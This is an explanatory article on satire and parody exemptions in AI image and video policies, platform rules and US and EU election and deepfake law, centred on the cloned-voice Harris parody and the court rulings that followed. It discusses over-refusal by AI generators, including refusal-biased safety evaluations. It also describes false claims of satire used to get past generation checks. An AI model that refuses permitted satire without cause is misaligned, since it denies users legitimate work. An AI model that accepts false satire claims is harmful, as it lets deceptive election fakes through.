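# Satire and parody exemptions in generative AI policies and how they are exploited

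## What a satire exemption is and where it applies

A satire exemption is a written or unwritten rule that allows satire or parody where similar content would be banned or need a full warning label. AI companies, social platforms and lawmakers all restrict deceptive images, video and audio of real people. Most of them make some exception for satire, because a complete ban on fake pictures of politicians would also prohibit political cartoons.

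A video from July 2024 shows why a satire exemption is hard to define. On 25 July Kamala Harris, then US vice president and the likely Democratic nominee, released the first advert of her presidential campaign. Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, responded a day later. He wrote that the advert was very well done and added, "So, of course, I had to produce a parody", according to a fact-check by the television station ABC10. He kept many of the pictures and the "Harris for President" branding, mixed in some real clips of her, and replaced the voice-over with an AI clone of her voice. The clone calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and boasts of four years under "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls posted the video on YouTube and X as "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's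 Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

That same Friday, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video from his own account with only the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The post drew 130 million views by X's count, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. Swenson (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* that the word "parody" was still on Kohls's post, one click away, but Musk's caption didn't direct viewers to it. Musk did not make clear that the video was satire until late on Sunday.

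The same video reached one audience under the title "PARODY", on the channel of a man known for such videos, and a far larger audience with no title. Commentators disagreed about whether the larger audience was fooled, and nobody in the coverage cited a survey of viewers. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but added that it gave the words more power. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was "certain" that most viewers would not take the video for a joke, while Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* called the parody "fairly self-evident". Some X users asked whether Musk had broken the platform's rules. California passed a law in response to the video, but a federal judge struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The argument continued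 after the election, and *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, July 2026) still treats it as an open question whether such videos are satire or "something darker".

A file's meaning can change in this way without a celebrity sharing it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram by the research group AI Forensics, describes a TikTok account that presented a clip of what looked like a nuclear explosion as footage from Iran. The clip's maker had posted the original on YouTube and openly marked it as AI.

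### Satire, parody and deepfake

Satire uses humour, irony or exaggeration to criticise people, institutions or conduct. Parody imitates a recognisable person, work or style for comic or critical effect. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that could pass as a genuine record of a real person, place or event.

Satire, parody and deepfake can all describe the same work, because satire refers to its purpose, parody to its method, and deepfake to how it looks to a viewer. Kohls's video is arguably all three, since it attacks a candidate, copies her advert, and uses a voice convincing enough to pass as real. Some overlap is to be expected because a parody has to resemble its target to work. *WISE* (2025), a study of satire detection, describes how satirical news copies the language of real news and differs only in subtle cues, such as an absurd scenario or a sarcastic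 tone. Readers must already know enough to notice these cues. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek call this knowledge "shared context" and argue that realistic AI video is eroding it.

Many researchers define deepfakes by intent instead. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort 826 papers by how they define the word. Of the 659 papers with a usable definition, 94.7 per cent covered deceptive uses and 16.7 per cent covered non-deceptive ones (some covered both). If deceit is part of the definition, a satirical deepfake is nearly a contradiction, and an exemption for it makes little sense. Definitions by technique can be too broad. California's lawyers, defending the state's law against Kohls, called a deepfake any manipulated media that digitally creates or swaps a person's likeness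 or voice, which includes even crude face-swap jokes. The technical boundary is also unclear, because people now mix AI generation with ordinary retouching in a single file, as *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) notes.

How much political AI content counts as deepfakes depends heavily on the definition. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by realism and tone. They rated 78.3 per cent as unrealistic, such as a candidate dressed as a film villain or a superhero. Realistic attacks, which most people picture when they hear the word "deepfake", made up 11.6 per cent, or about eight items. If a deepfake has to look real, most of this collection would not count. The sample is small and comes from a database of incidents, so it cannot show how much of everything people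 post is deceptive, but it suggests that a rule against all AI images of politicians would mainly affect jokes and fan art.

A false claim of satire is an attempt to gain the exemption by calling content satire when someone made or shared it to be believed. *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, from the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes people who say "just joking!" after a video has done its harm. WITNESS reviewed more than 70 deepfakes with MIT's Open Documentary Lab. Such a claim is hard to refute because a video's purpose can't be determined from its pixels.

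### Four points of decision

Up to four decisions determine whether a fake reaches its audience. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), a collection of case studies from the non-profit Partnership on AI, divides the field into builders of tools, creators, and distributors. A builder decides twice, when its staff write the policy and when its software checks a request. A distributor, usually a platform, decides how to treat the post. Legislators and courts can overrule any of these decisions.

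Company staff write rules based on categories and past abuses, without a particular image to judge. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Applying that phrase means predicting how strangers will interpret an image that does not exist yet.

The check at generation deals with one request at a time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that first compares the request with the policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. A request that passes goes to the image generator. A separate safety reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the user's intent and the company's policies, examines the text, any picture the user has uploaded, and then the finished image before the user sees it. This check has the prompt, which later decision-makers normally don't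 get, but there is no caption or audience to consider because nobody has posted the image yet. The model also cannot verify a user's claim that the picture is for a humour magazine.

A platform's moderators don't have the prompt, but they can look at the caption, the account and its history, the replies and the reach. They can also compare an original with a repost, as X could with Kohls's post and Musk's. Provenance data, meaning metadata or an invisible watermark that records how a file was made, may survive, and OpenAI adds both kinds to its images. This data can establish that a model made the picture, but not whether the picture is satire. A platform that moderates by machine may also use little of the context it holds, and anlen and Cizek warn of automated systems that remove satire without understanding it.

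Legislators, much like a company's policy staff, write rules in advance for cases they have not seen. Judges can know the most because they can read both posts, hear from the maker and test each side's claims, but they rule last. The final ruling on California's law came thirteen months after the video and almost ten months after the election.

| Decision-maker | Prompt | Image | Caption | Account | Audience |
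|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff writing the company's rule | Past examples | Past examples | No | No | No |
| Check at generation | Yes | Yes | Only if the user describes it | Possibly | No |
| Platform | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, from replies and reach |
| Court | If a party produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes | From evidence, late |

Every row before the last is incomplete. The generator's check has the best evidence of what the user asked for but none of how people will encounter the result, while the platform has evidence of how people encounter it but not of what the user requested.

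### Four forms of exemption

A written exemption names satire or parody and sets a condition. X's policy exempts memes and satire unless they cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". California's law also exempted satire if it carried a visible label disclosing that the content was AI-made, altered or a parody. Both satirists and people who want to abuse the exemption can cite wording like this when they appeal.

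A policy can permit satire without mentioning it if its ban is narrow enough. OpenAI's likeness clause, which does not mention satire, covers only uses that could confuse people about what is authentic, so it does not cover an obvious caricature. Realistic satire is left unprotected because the clause covers it and offers no defence for it.

A rule can also require disclosure for satire but ask for less of it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the article treats "evidently artistic or satirical content" differently. This lighter labelling duty is a compromise that aims to keep strangers from being misled without spoiling the joke with a prominent notice. Leibowicz and Cardona take a similar view of voluntary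 practice, arguing that creative work should carry a label, but a different kind from the one used for news or information.

Under case-by-case discretion, the person or system reviewing a request decides whether to allow it. In March 2025, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a move in this direction in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards judging the likely harm. Discretion suits satire because satire is hard to define, but outsiders can hardly audit the decisions. Leibowicz and Cardona want companies to document how they decide grey-area cases, but doubt that voluntary commitments will make them do so.

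Companies combine these forms. For public figures, OpenAI's policy does not mention satire and its check allows discretion, so a cartoonist cannot tell from the published rules alone which pictures the generator will make.

### Four test cases

Four sample requests bring out where rules differ.

A cartoon of a named head of state as a baby is satire but not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event. Refusing to generate one therefore requires a reason other than deception. Stanusch and colleagues found that politicians as toddlers were one of two common types of AI satire in search results for Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

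(b) A photorealistic image of the same person being arrested is hard to classify because politicians do get arrested. Most of the satire that Stanusch and colleagues found was also photorealistic, but its absurd subject matter made it recognizable as satire. Here, any joke would have to come from a caption, which the generator's check never receives. A media representative interviewed for *Regulating Reality* (2025) said, "What's wrong is misrepresentation", and the image alone is not enough to determine whether it misrepresents anything.

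(c) A video titled "parody" shows a candidate speaking invented lines in a cloned voice, as the Harris video did. The evidence that it is satire is in the title, which anyone who reposts the clip can drop. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also cover "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, so OpenAI may treat one satirist's clip differently from a campaign's fortieth variant of it.

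(d) A joke notice that gives a false polling date doesn't need anyone's face or voice, so rules about likeness don't cover it, but rules about elections do. OpenAI separately prohibits "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. The harm is also different, because if one reader in a hundred turns up on the wrong day, that person loses a vote even if the other ninety-nine laughed.

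### The two errors

Any satire exemption can fail by blocking satire that the policy allows or by letting deception through. The first error is called over-refusal when an AI system makes it. If the reviewer and the available information stay the same, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose a check rates each request by how likely the result is to mislead, and refuses everything above a cut-off. A low cut-off blocks the fake arrest in case (b) but also some harmless caricatures. A higher cut-off allows those caricatures but also some fake arrests. Only a better reviewer or more information can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is why it matters so much who can see the caption.

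Letting a deception through is a more visible error than blocking a cartoon, because the deception may end up in the news and the cartoon is never made. The OpenAI essay acknowledges that this draws a company's staff toward broad restrictions, which "always feel safest (and easiest!)", and that people rarely consider the value lost when something never gets made.

Published measurements can also favour refusal. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the political category, 0.35 per cent of these prompts resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user of the main model. The test has no matching set of legitimate satire to measure wrongful refusals, so a generator could reach zero by refusing every political request. The evaluation lists religious satire among the content that the safeguards are supposed to block.

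## What American courts protect as parody

American law has no single parody defence. Courts apply different tests depending on whether a copyright owner alleges copying, a trademark owner alleges that buyers will mistake who made a product, or a politician alleges injury to reputation or feelings. A parody that passes one test can fail another. In recent years states have also acted against realistic fakes that mislead voters, and most of the recent cases concern whether the First Amendment allows them to do so. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so an AI company may refuse to generate a cartoon that no state could ban.

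### Copyright and trademark

The copyright rule comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. US law excuses unlicensed copying if it is "fair use", which judges decide from four factors. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market. The Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use. The justices reasoned that a parodist has to copy something recognisable in order to make fun of it, whereas a songwriter who borrows a famous tune to mock something else could have written a new one and needs a better reason for copying. Copyright lawyers call that second kind of borrowing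 "satire". In this one field, therefore, a defendant has a stronger case if the work is called parody rather than satire.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a studio's famous cartoon mouse as a corrupt senator. *Campbell* helps the user much more if the picture ridicules the studio than if it only borrows the mouse to ridicule the senator, however good the political point. Typing "parody" into the prompt isn't enough to make the picture a parody, because a court would compare the finished picture with the original. Henderson and colleagues point to research showing that the first fair use factor, especially whether the new work transforms the old one, tends to decide these cases. They expect generative models to fall into a grey area, since some outputs look a lot like the training data and others look nothing like it.

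*Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) concerned a squeaky dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle and named "Bad Spaniels". Lower courts had a special First Amendment test for expressive works, under which trademark owners rarely win. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this test does not apply when a seller uses the imitation as a brand for its own goods. The joke still counts as evidence against confusion, because shoppers are less likely to think that a company is mocking itself. In January 2025, after the case returned to Arizona, the district judge found that the toy was unlikely to confuse anyone. The judge still ruled against VIP because the toy tarnished a famous brand by associating the whiskey with dog excrement, which is a separate wrong in trademark law. For AI images, the distinction is between putting a logo inside a joke and selling goods under a joke version of the logo.

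### Public figures and "actual facts"

*Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock Campari advert in Hustler magazine in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page called it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the advert as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for that kind of distress without proving a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The justices feared that if outrageousness were enough for liability, jurors would punish cartoons they disliked.

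The maker of a deepfake always knows that the event did not happen, so the knowledge requirement in this test, read literally, protects nobody who makes one. The outcome then depends on whether a reasonable viewer would take the content as fact, which a good voice clone makes more likely. The Texas Supreme Court faced the same problem in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a case about a satirical news story. It required proof that the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the story for fact. That version of the test protects a satirist who honestly misjudged the audience, but not someone who counted on the audience being fooled.

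The Falwell advert also shows that a ruling on one legal claim can leave others open. Falwell mailed copies of it to supporters to raise money, and Hustler sued him for copyright infringement but lost because a federal appeals court found his copying to be fair use. Kohls's Harris video also raises separate questions about whether anyone could take its words as fact, whether he could reuse her campaign's footage, and whether he could clone her voice. A ruling on one would not decide the others. The law on voices and faces also varies by state. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that most states give people some "right of publicity" against the misuse of their likeness, but some give none.

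### Whether a parody must announce itself

The Supreme Court wrote in a footnote to *Campbell* that parody works whether or not it is labeled and need not state the obvious. *Novak v. City of Parma* tested that idea on a parody that some people believed. In 2016 Anthony Novak created a Facebook page imitating that of the police department in Parma, Ohio. His posts included a job advert that discouraged minorities from applying. Some residents called the police. When the department posted a warning about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto his own page and deleted readers' comments that said his page was fake. The police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him of disrupting police operations.

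Novak sued, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit go ahead. Judge Amul Thapar wrote that parodists do not have to spoil the joke by labeling it, and that the test is what a reasonable reader would think, even if a hundred other readers were confused. In 2022 the same court ended the suit, holding that the officers had legal immunity because they could reasonably have believed that deleting the comments and copying the warning were not protected parody. The court found that earlier cases had not clearly settled whether those acts were protected, and it did not settle the question itself. A parodist in the states the circuit covers therefore has no general duty to add a label, but takes a risk by removing evidence that the page is a joke.

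### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 targeted people who post election deepfakes, and AB 2655 targeted the platforms that carry them.

AB 2839 covered audio and visual media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law banned distributing such media if they showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it.

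Satire was lawful only with the notice "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. With "video" filled in, the notice has 64 characters, while the slogan "Harris for President" has 20. If the slogan was the largest text in Kohls's video, the notice would have needed more than three times as much room in every frame. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that in many cases such a notice would fill the whole screen and so rule out the video. For comparison, it cited an appeals court decision against a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20 per cent of an advert.

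Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California first blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, calling it a "blunt tool that hinders humorous expression", as Law360's *Kohls v. Bonta et al* reports. He left only a requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only recordings in force. California did not appeal against this first injunction.

Mendez's final ruling, on 29 August 2025, made the injunction permanent and applied it to the entire law. He used strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to do it. The law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination. It also covered much more than defamation,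 since almost anyone could sue and nobody had to prove actual harm.

California argued that Kohls was not at risk under the law because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez rejected this, partly because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones and partly because the state had earlier told him that a voter could have believed the Harris video. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. The state's own lawyers had given different answers about whether a video was legal, so a satirist could hardly be expected to know.

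AB 2655 required social media companies to take down deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged the law. Mendez ruled for them on 5 August 2025 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, according to Legal Newsline. Mendez's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) barred California from enforcing the law against the two companies, and the state separately agreed not to enforce it against Kohls and the other individual challengers.

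California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and asked it in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. X Corp. filed its answer in March, and its law firm counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers (Cahill, 2026). Kohls, Rumble and others argued in a separate brief that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The appeal does not cover AB 2839's compulsory notice, so a win for California would not establish that a state may require labels on satire.

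### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law has no exception for satire. It defines a deepfake as a recording or image of something a person did not say or do, "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it is real. Sharing one within 90 days before an election is a crime if the person depicted has not consented and the sharer knows or has reason to know that it is a deepfake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the restricted period and made convicted candidates forfeit their nomination or office.

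Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for the Eighth Circuit that Kohls could not sue because the law did not apply to his video. By labelling it a parody, Kohls had told viewers that it could not reasonably be read as "stating actual facts". That phrase comes from the Supreme Court's defamation cases, so Colloton in effect read their protection for parody into a statute that does not mention parody. Colloton agreed with the trial judge that the law arguably covered Franson's repost, which had no label. There was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had found the video realistic.

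The statute therefore did not cover the video on Kohls's channel but arguably covered the same file on Franson's. In a petition for rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the statute depends only on how realistic the video is, and that the word "parody" appears in the title but not in the video itself. This is a fair criticism of how the court read the statute, but it is awkward for Kohls, because if the label doesn't count, his own video may be a crime in Minnesota.

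The Eighth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction to Franson, who had voted for the law as a legislator, because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for one. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it later denied a rehearing. X Corp.'s separate challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, has not produced a ruling on free speech either. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the company's Section 230 claim in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it. The court is holding Kohls's suit for possible coordination with X's, according to the latest entry in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's running history of the case. Minnesota's law remained enforceable in the meantime.

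### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 banned the reckless distribution of "materially deceptive media" about candidates or ballot questions from February of each election year until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and an offence intended to cause violence was a felony. The satirical news site The Babylon Bee and Hawaii resident Dawn O'Brien sued in 2025. O'Brien planned to mock Governor Josh Green with AI images, including one of him holding up a sign announcing the end of free speech.

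The act had no specific exception for satire. It exempted any media with a notice that the content was manipulated and showed something that did not occur. As in California, the notice had to run throughout a video and match the size of its largest text. Anyone who had edited existing footage also had to cite the original source. The act exempted developers and providers of the technology used to create a fake. It also exempted online services that carried other people's content, unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. The legal risk therefore fell mostly on the person who posted the content, not on the AI company.

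On 30 January 2026, three days before the restricted period was due to start, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), permanently barred the state officials from enforcing the act. The court relied heavily on the California ruling, but it also found problems specific to Hawaii's act. The act covered anything made with "digital technology" without defining the term, and the state's lawyer conceded that it applied even to a private message seen by one person. It also required no actual harm, only a "risk" of changing votes. The ruling did not consider Act 247, a new law on artificial intelligence that Green signed on 14 July 2026 and that opens with a finding about realistic digital imitation of individuals.

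### Speed, labels and narrower laws

The states argue that a convincing fake can do its damage before anyone corrects it. Alvarez, an expert witness for both California and Hawaii, described political deepfakes as "sticky" and too fast for a government to answer. California's legislators could also point to the robocalls that used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary.

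Mendez replied that California had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. The challengers' expert cited Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, as a remedy already working at scale. In the Hawaii case, the challengers' expert cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced the spread of misinformation. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching people about the media helps them spot fakes, and objected mainly that it costs more than a ban. The federal district court in Hawaii responded that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

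The states' argument is strongest for the last few days of a campaign. Musk took two days to tell his followers that the Harris video was satire, and a similar delay starting the weekend before a vote could last past the election. A study showing that corrections reduce sharing doesn't establish that they reach people who have already seen the fake and are about to vote. On this point, the courts relied more on the burden of proof than on evidence that counter-speech works. Minnesota might have built a better record, but the trial judge struck one of its two expert declarations on this question because it cited nonexistent articles generated by ChatGPT.

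The restricted periods, however, lasted about six months in California and about nine in Hawaii, far longer than the last few days of a campaign. A ban limited to the final week, and to fakes that cause provable harm, would have fit the argument from speed much better. Mendez suggested several narrower versions, including one that would let only a candidate who had actually been harmed sue.

The states also argue that voters have an interest in knowing what is real, and that a label informs them without banning anything. California compared its label to the disclosures of who paid for an advert, which election law already requires and courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work and a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", whereas a funding line doesn't interfere with an advert's message.

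This reply is strong against a notice that fills the screen but weaker against a small one. Kohls put "PARODY" in his own title and millions of people still watched the video, so a label evidently doesn't spoil every joke. But Mendez's reasoning applies strict scrutiny to any compelled notice on satire, whatever its size. A state defending a small corner label in his court would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. A higher court could treat small labels differently from large ones, but none has yet done so.

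### How the statutes word the exception

Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* finds no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. The laws that reached court differ most in what they require of satirists.

| Law | Banned or restricted content | Treatment of satire | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person | Lawful only with a notice as large as any other text | Permanent injunction, August 2025 |
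| California AB 2655 | Deceptive election content on large platforms | Exempt, with no notice required | Permanent injunction for X and Rumble, August 2025; California appealed |
| Minnesota § 609.771 | Fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them | No exception, but the Eighth Circuit treats a labelled parody as outside the definition | No injunction; free speech claims undecided |
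| Hawaii Act 191 | Media that would make a reasonable viewer believe the fake | No exception for satire; any media with a large notice is exempt | Permanent injunction, January 2026 |

Texas's 2019 law defines a deepfake video as one made "with the intent to deceive", which excludes sincere satire without mentioning it. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what the maker intended. This protects satirists better than a labeling requirement does, but it also helps anyone who falsely claims satire and leaves no record of their real purpose.

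The NO FAKES bill in Congress would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The version introduced in April 2025 excludes replicas used for "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, and does not require them to be labeled. Judges would have to decide whether a joke was genuine. The bill was still a proposal when Rosenberg discussed it after the release of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

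### The four test cases in an American court

The cartoon of a head of state as a baby is the easiest case. Nobody could take it as a statement of fact, so *Hustler* protects it, and it falls outside the definition of a deepfake in every statute in the table. It would raise a copyright problem only if the artist had borrowed someone else's character.

The photorealistic arrest has much less protection. A reasonable viewer could take a picture of a politician in handcuffs as a claim that the police arrested them, and the maker knows that they did not. Without a caption, the picture looks like defamation. A caption or a well-known satirical account could change that reading, so a court would want to see the whole post. If the person is a candidate in Minnesota and the election is less than 90 days away, sharing the picture to influence the vote may also be a crime. American election laws would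 normally not apply to a picture of a foreign president, who is not on any American ballot.

Whether the "parody" title protects the video with the cloned voice depends on the state and on who posts it. Minnesota's law does not cover the original post because of its title, but it may cover a repost without the title. In California, the title alone would not have satisfied AB 2839, though the state can no longer enforce that law against Kohls. Neither law determines whether the maker is liable for using the candidate's voice under a state's right of publicity, or for any footage the maker copied.

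A joke notice with a false polling date gets the least protection. The Supreme Court wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Mendez said California could write a narrower law on the time, date, place and manner of voting. Hawaii already had a law that prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote. Such laws are easier to defend because officials can check the date of an election without judging anyone's opinion of a candidate. The harm is also specific, and a correction the next day comes too late for someone who missed the vote.

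Even so, prosecutions over election misinformation can fail. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. The Second Circuit overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy, and it left open whether the First Amendment protected the images. Under a statute aimed directly at false voting information, like Hawaii's, prosecutors would not have to prove a conspiracy, but they would have to prove that the person knew the information was false. That is easy to prove about an invented date. A case about a notice so absurd that no reasonable voter could follow it would be harder to argue.

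## What European law requires of satire and deepfakes

The European Union's AI Act requires professionals who publish a satirical deepfake to disclose that AI made or altered it, though the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil the joke. By contrast, federal judges in California and Hawaii struck down laws that required labels on political satire.

Two courts shape European law on satire and deepfakes. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU legislation, including the AI Act and the copyright directives. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. EU law must protect speech at least as strongly as the Convention does.

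### Who has to disclose a deepfake

Article 50 of the AI Act gives separate duties to "providers", who supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. A provider such as OpenAI must put a machine-readable mark in its output and provide a way to detect it. A deployer must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission (2026) explained both duties in guidelines of 20 July, which advise regulators and companies but do not bind judges. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need a special tool to find it.

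The deployer's duty in Article 50(4) covers only professional use. A student who makes a fake for friends does not have to label it, but a satirical magazine does, and a YouTuber who earns a living from parody videos probably does too. The rule is weak on reposts because the duty falls on the person who used the AI system. Someone who only shares a finished video, as Musk did with the Harris parody, does not appear to have to label it, however many people see it.

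*Labelling requirements under the AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which deployers must label. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would give extra time under Article 50 only to providers of generators already on the market, who had to add the hidden marks. It did not propose postponing the deployer's duty, which includes the satire clause.

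The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles an existing subject, such as a person, an object or an event, and could falsely appear to someone to be "authentic or truthful". The maker's intention is irrelevant. The guidelines interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, but exclude dragons and car-driving elephants.

The test in American statutes is what a reasonable person would believe. Under the European guidelines, deployers should consider everyone likely to see the content, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI, rather than an average viewer. A fake that would mislead only people in those groups can still count as a deepfake. Deployers do not have to allow for unforeseeable audiences reached when strangers later share the content.

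### What "evidently" satirical means

Article 50(4) relaxes the disclosure duty for a deepfake that is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil "enjoyment of the work". The guidelines prescribe no size or wording, and leave the deployer to consider the work, its audience and its setting. A small notice in the corner would probably be enough, whereas California required text as large as any other on the screen. But the disclosure must be clear and reach viewers by the time they first see the content, so a line in the closing credits seems too late.

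The guidelines describe satirical works as ones intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. "Evidently" means that the people who see the work can tell that it belongs in that category. The Commission wants a strict reading, because a lighter disclosure leaves more room for deception, and it excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. It lists three factors:

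- whether the content has a recognisable satirical style, such as irony or exaggeration;
- whether it appears in a place that people associate with satire;
- what the audience expects there.

A work that is both creative and informative is treated as informative, so it needs the standard label. The guidelines include examples that show roughly where the boundaries are.

| Content | What a professional user must disclose |
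|---|---|
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Nothing, because it is not a deepfake |
| A cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event | Nothing, because it is not a deepfake |
| An altered image of a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies | AI origin, in a form that suits the work |
| Celebrities in activities that never happened, with no satirical or fictional purpose | AI origin, with the standard label |

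The satire clause is narrow. Content is a deepfake only if some viewers could take it for real, and a deepfake gets the lighter label only if viewers can tell that it is satire. A clip on a satirical television programme can meet both conditions, because the politician looks and sounds genuine but viewers know the programme is satirical. On an open platform, the inexperienced viewers whose confusion makes the clip a deepfake are also the least likely to recognise it as satire. A deadpan imitation therefore risks having to carry the standard label, although it may be the kind of satire that would benefit most from the lighter one.

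Deployers must disclose, and they can demonstrate compliance by voluntarily following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The law firm Orrick's August guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), matches Article 50 with the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content and reproduces the Commission's proposed "AI-generated" icons.

Labelling an unlawful deepfake does not make it lawful. A satirist who discloses everything correctly can still infringe copyright, data protection law or a person's rights over their own face and voice. Sexual content has its own rules. Kammer (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* that the European Parliament voted in June 2026 for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes.

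### Satire under the platform rules

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including actual or foreseeable harm to elections and public debate, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. In doing so, they must take care not to infringe their users' freedom of expression, a duty the First Amendment does not place on American platforms.

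Enarsson (2025), in *The Disinformation Dilemma*, points to a gap in this system. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in July 2025, does not count satire and parody as disinformation. The act does not define disinformation or mention satire. Yet memes and deepfakes in satirical form can create the risks that platforms must reduce, and neither text explains how a moderator should tell protected satire from disinformation presented as a joke. Enarsson calls the result a "satire loophole" and thinks the blanket exclusion may be too simple.

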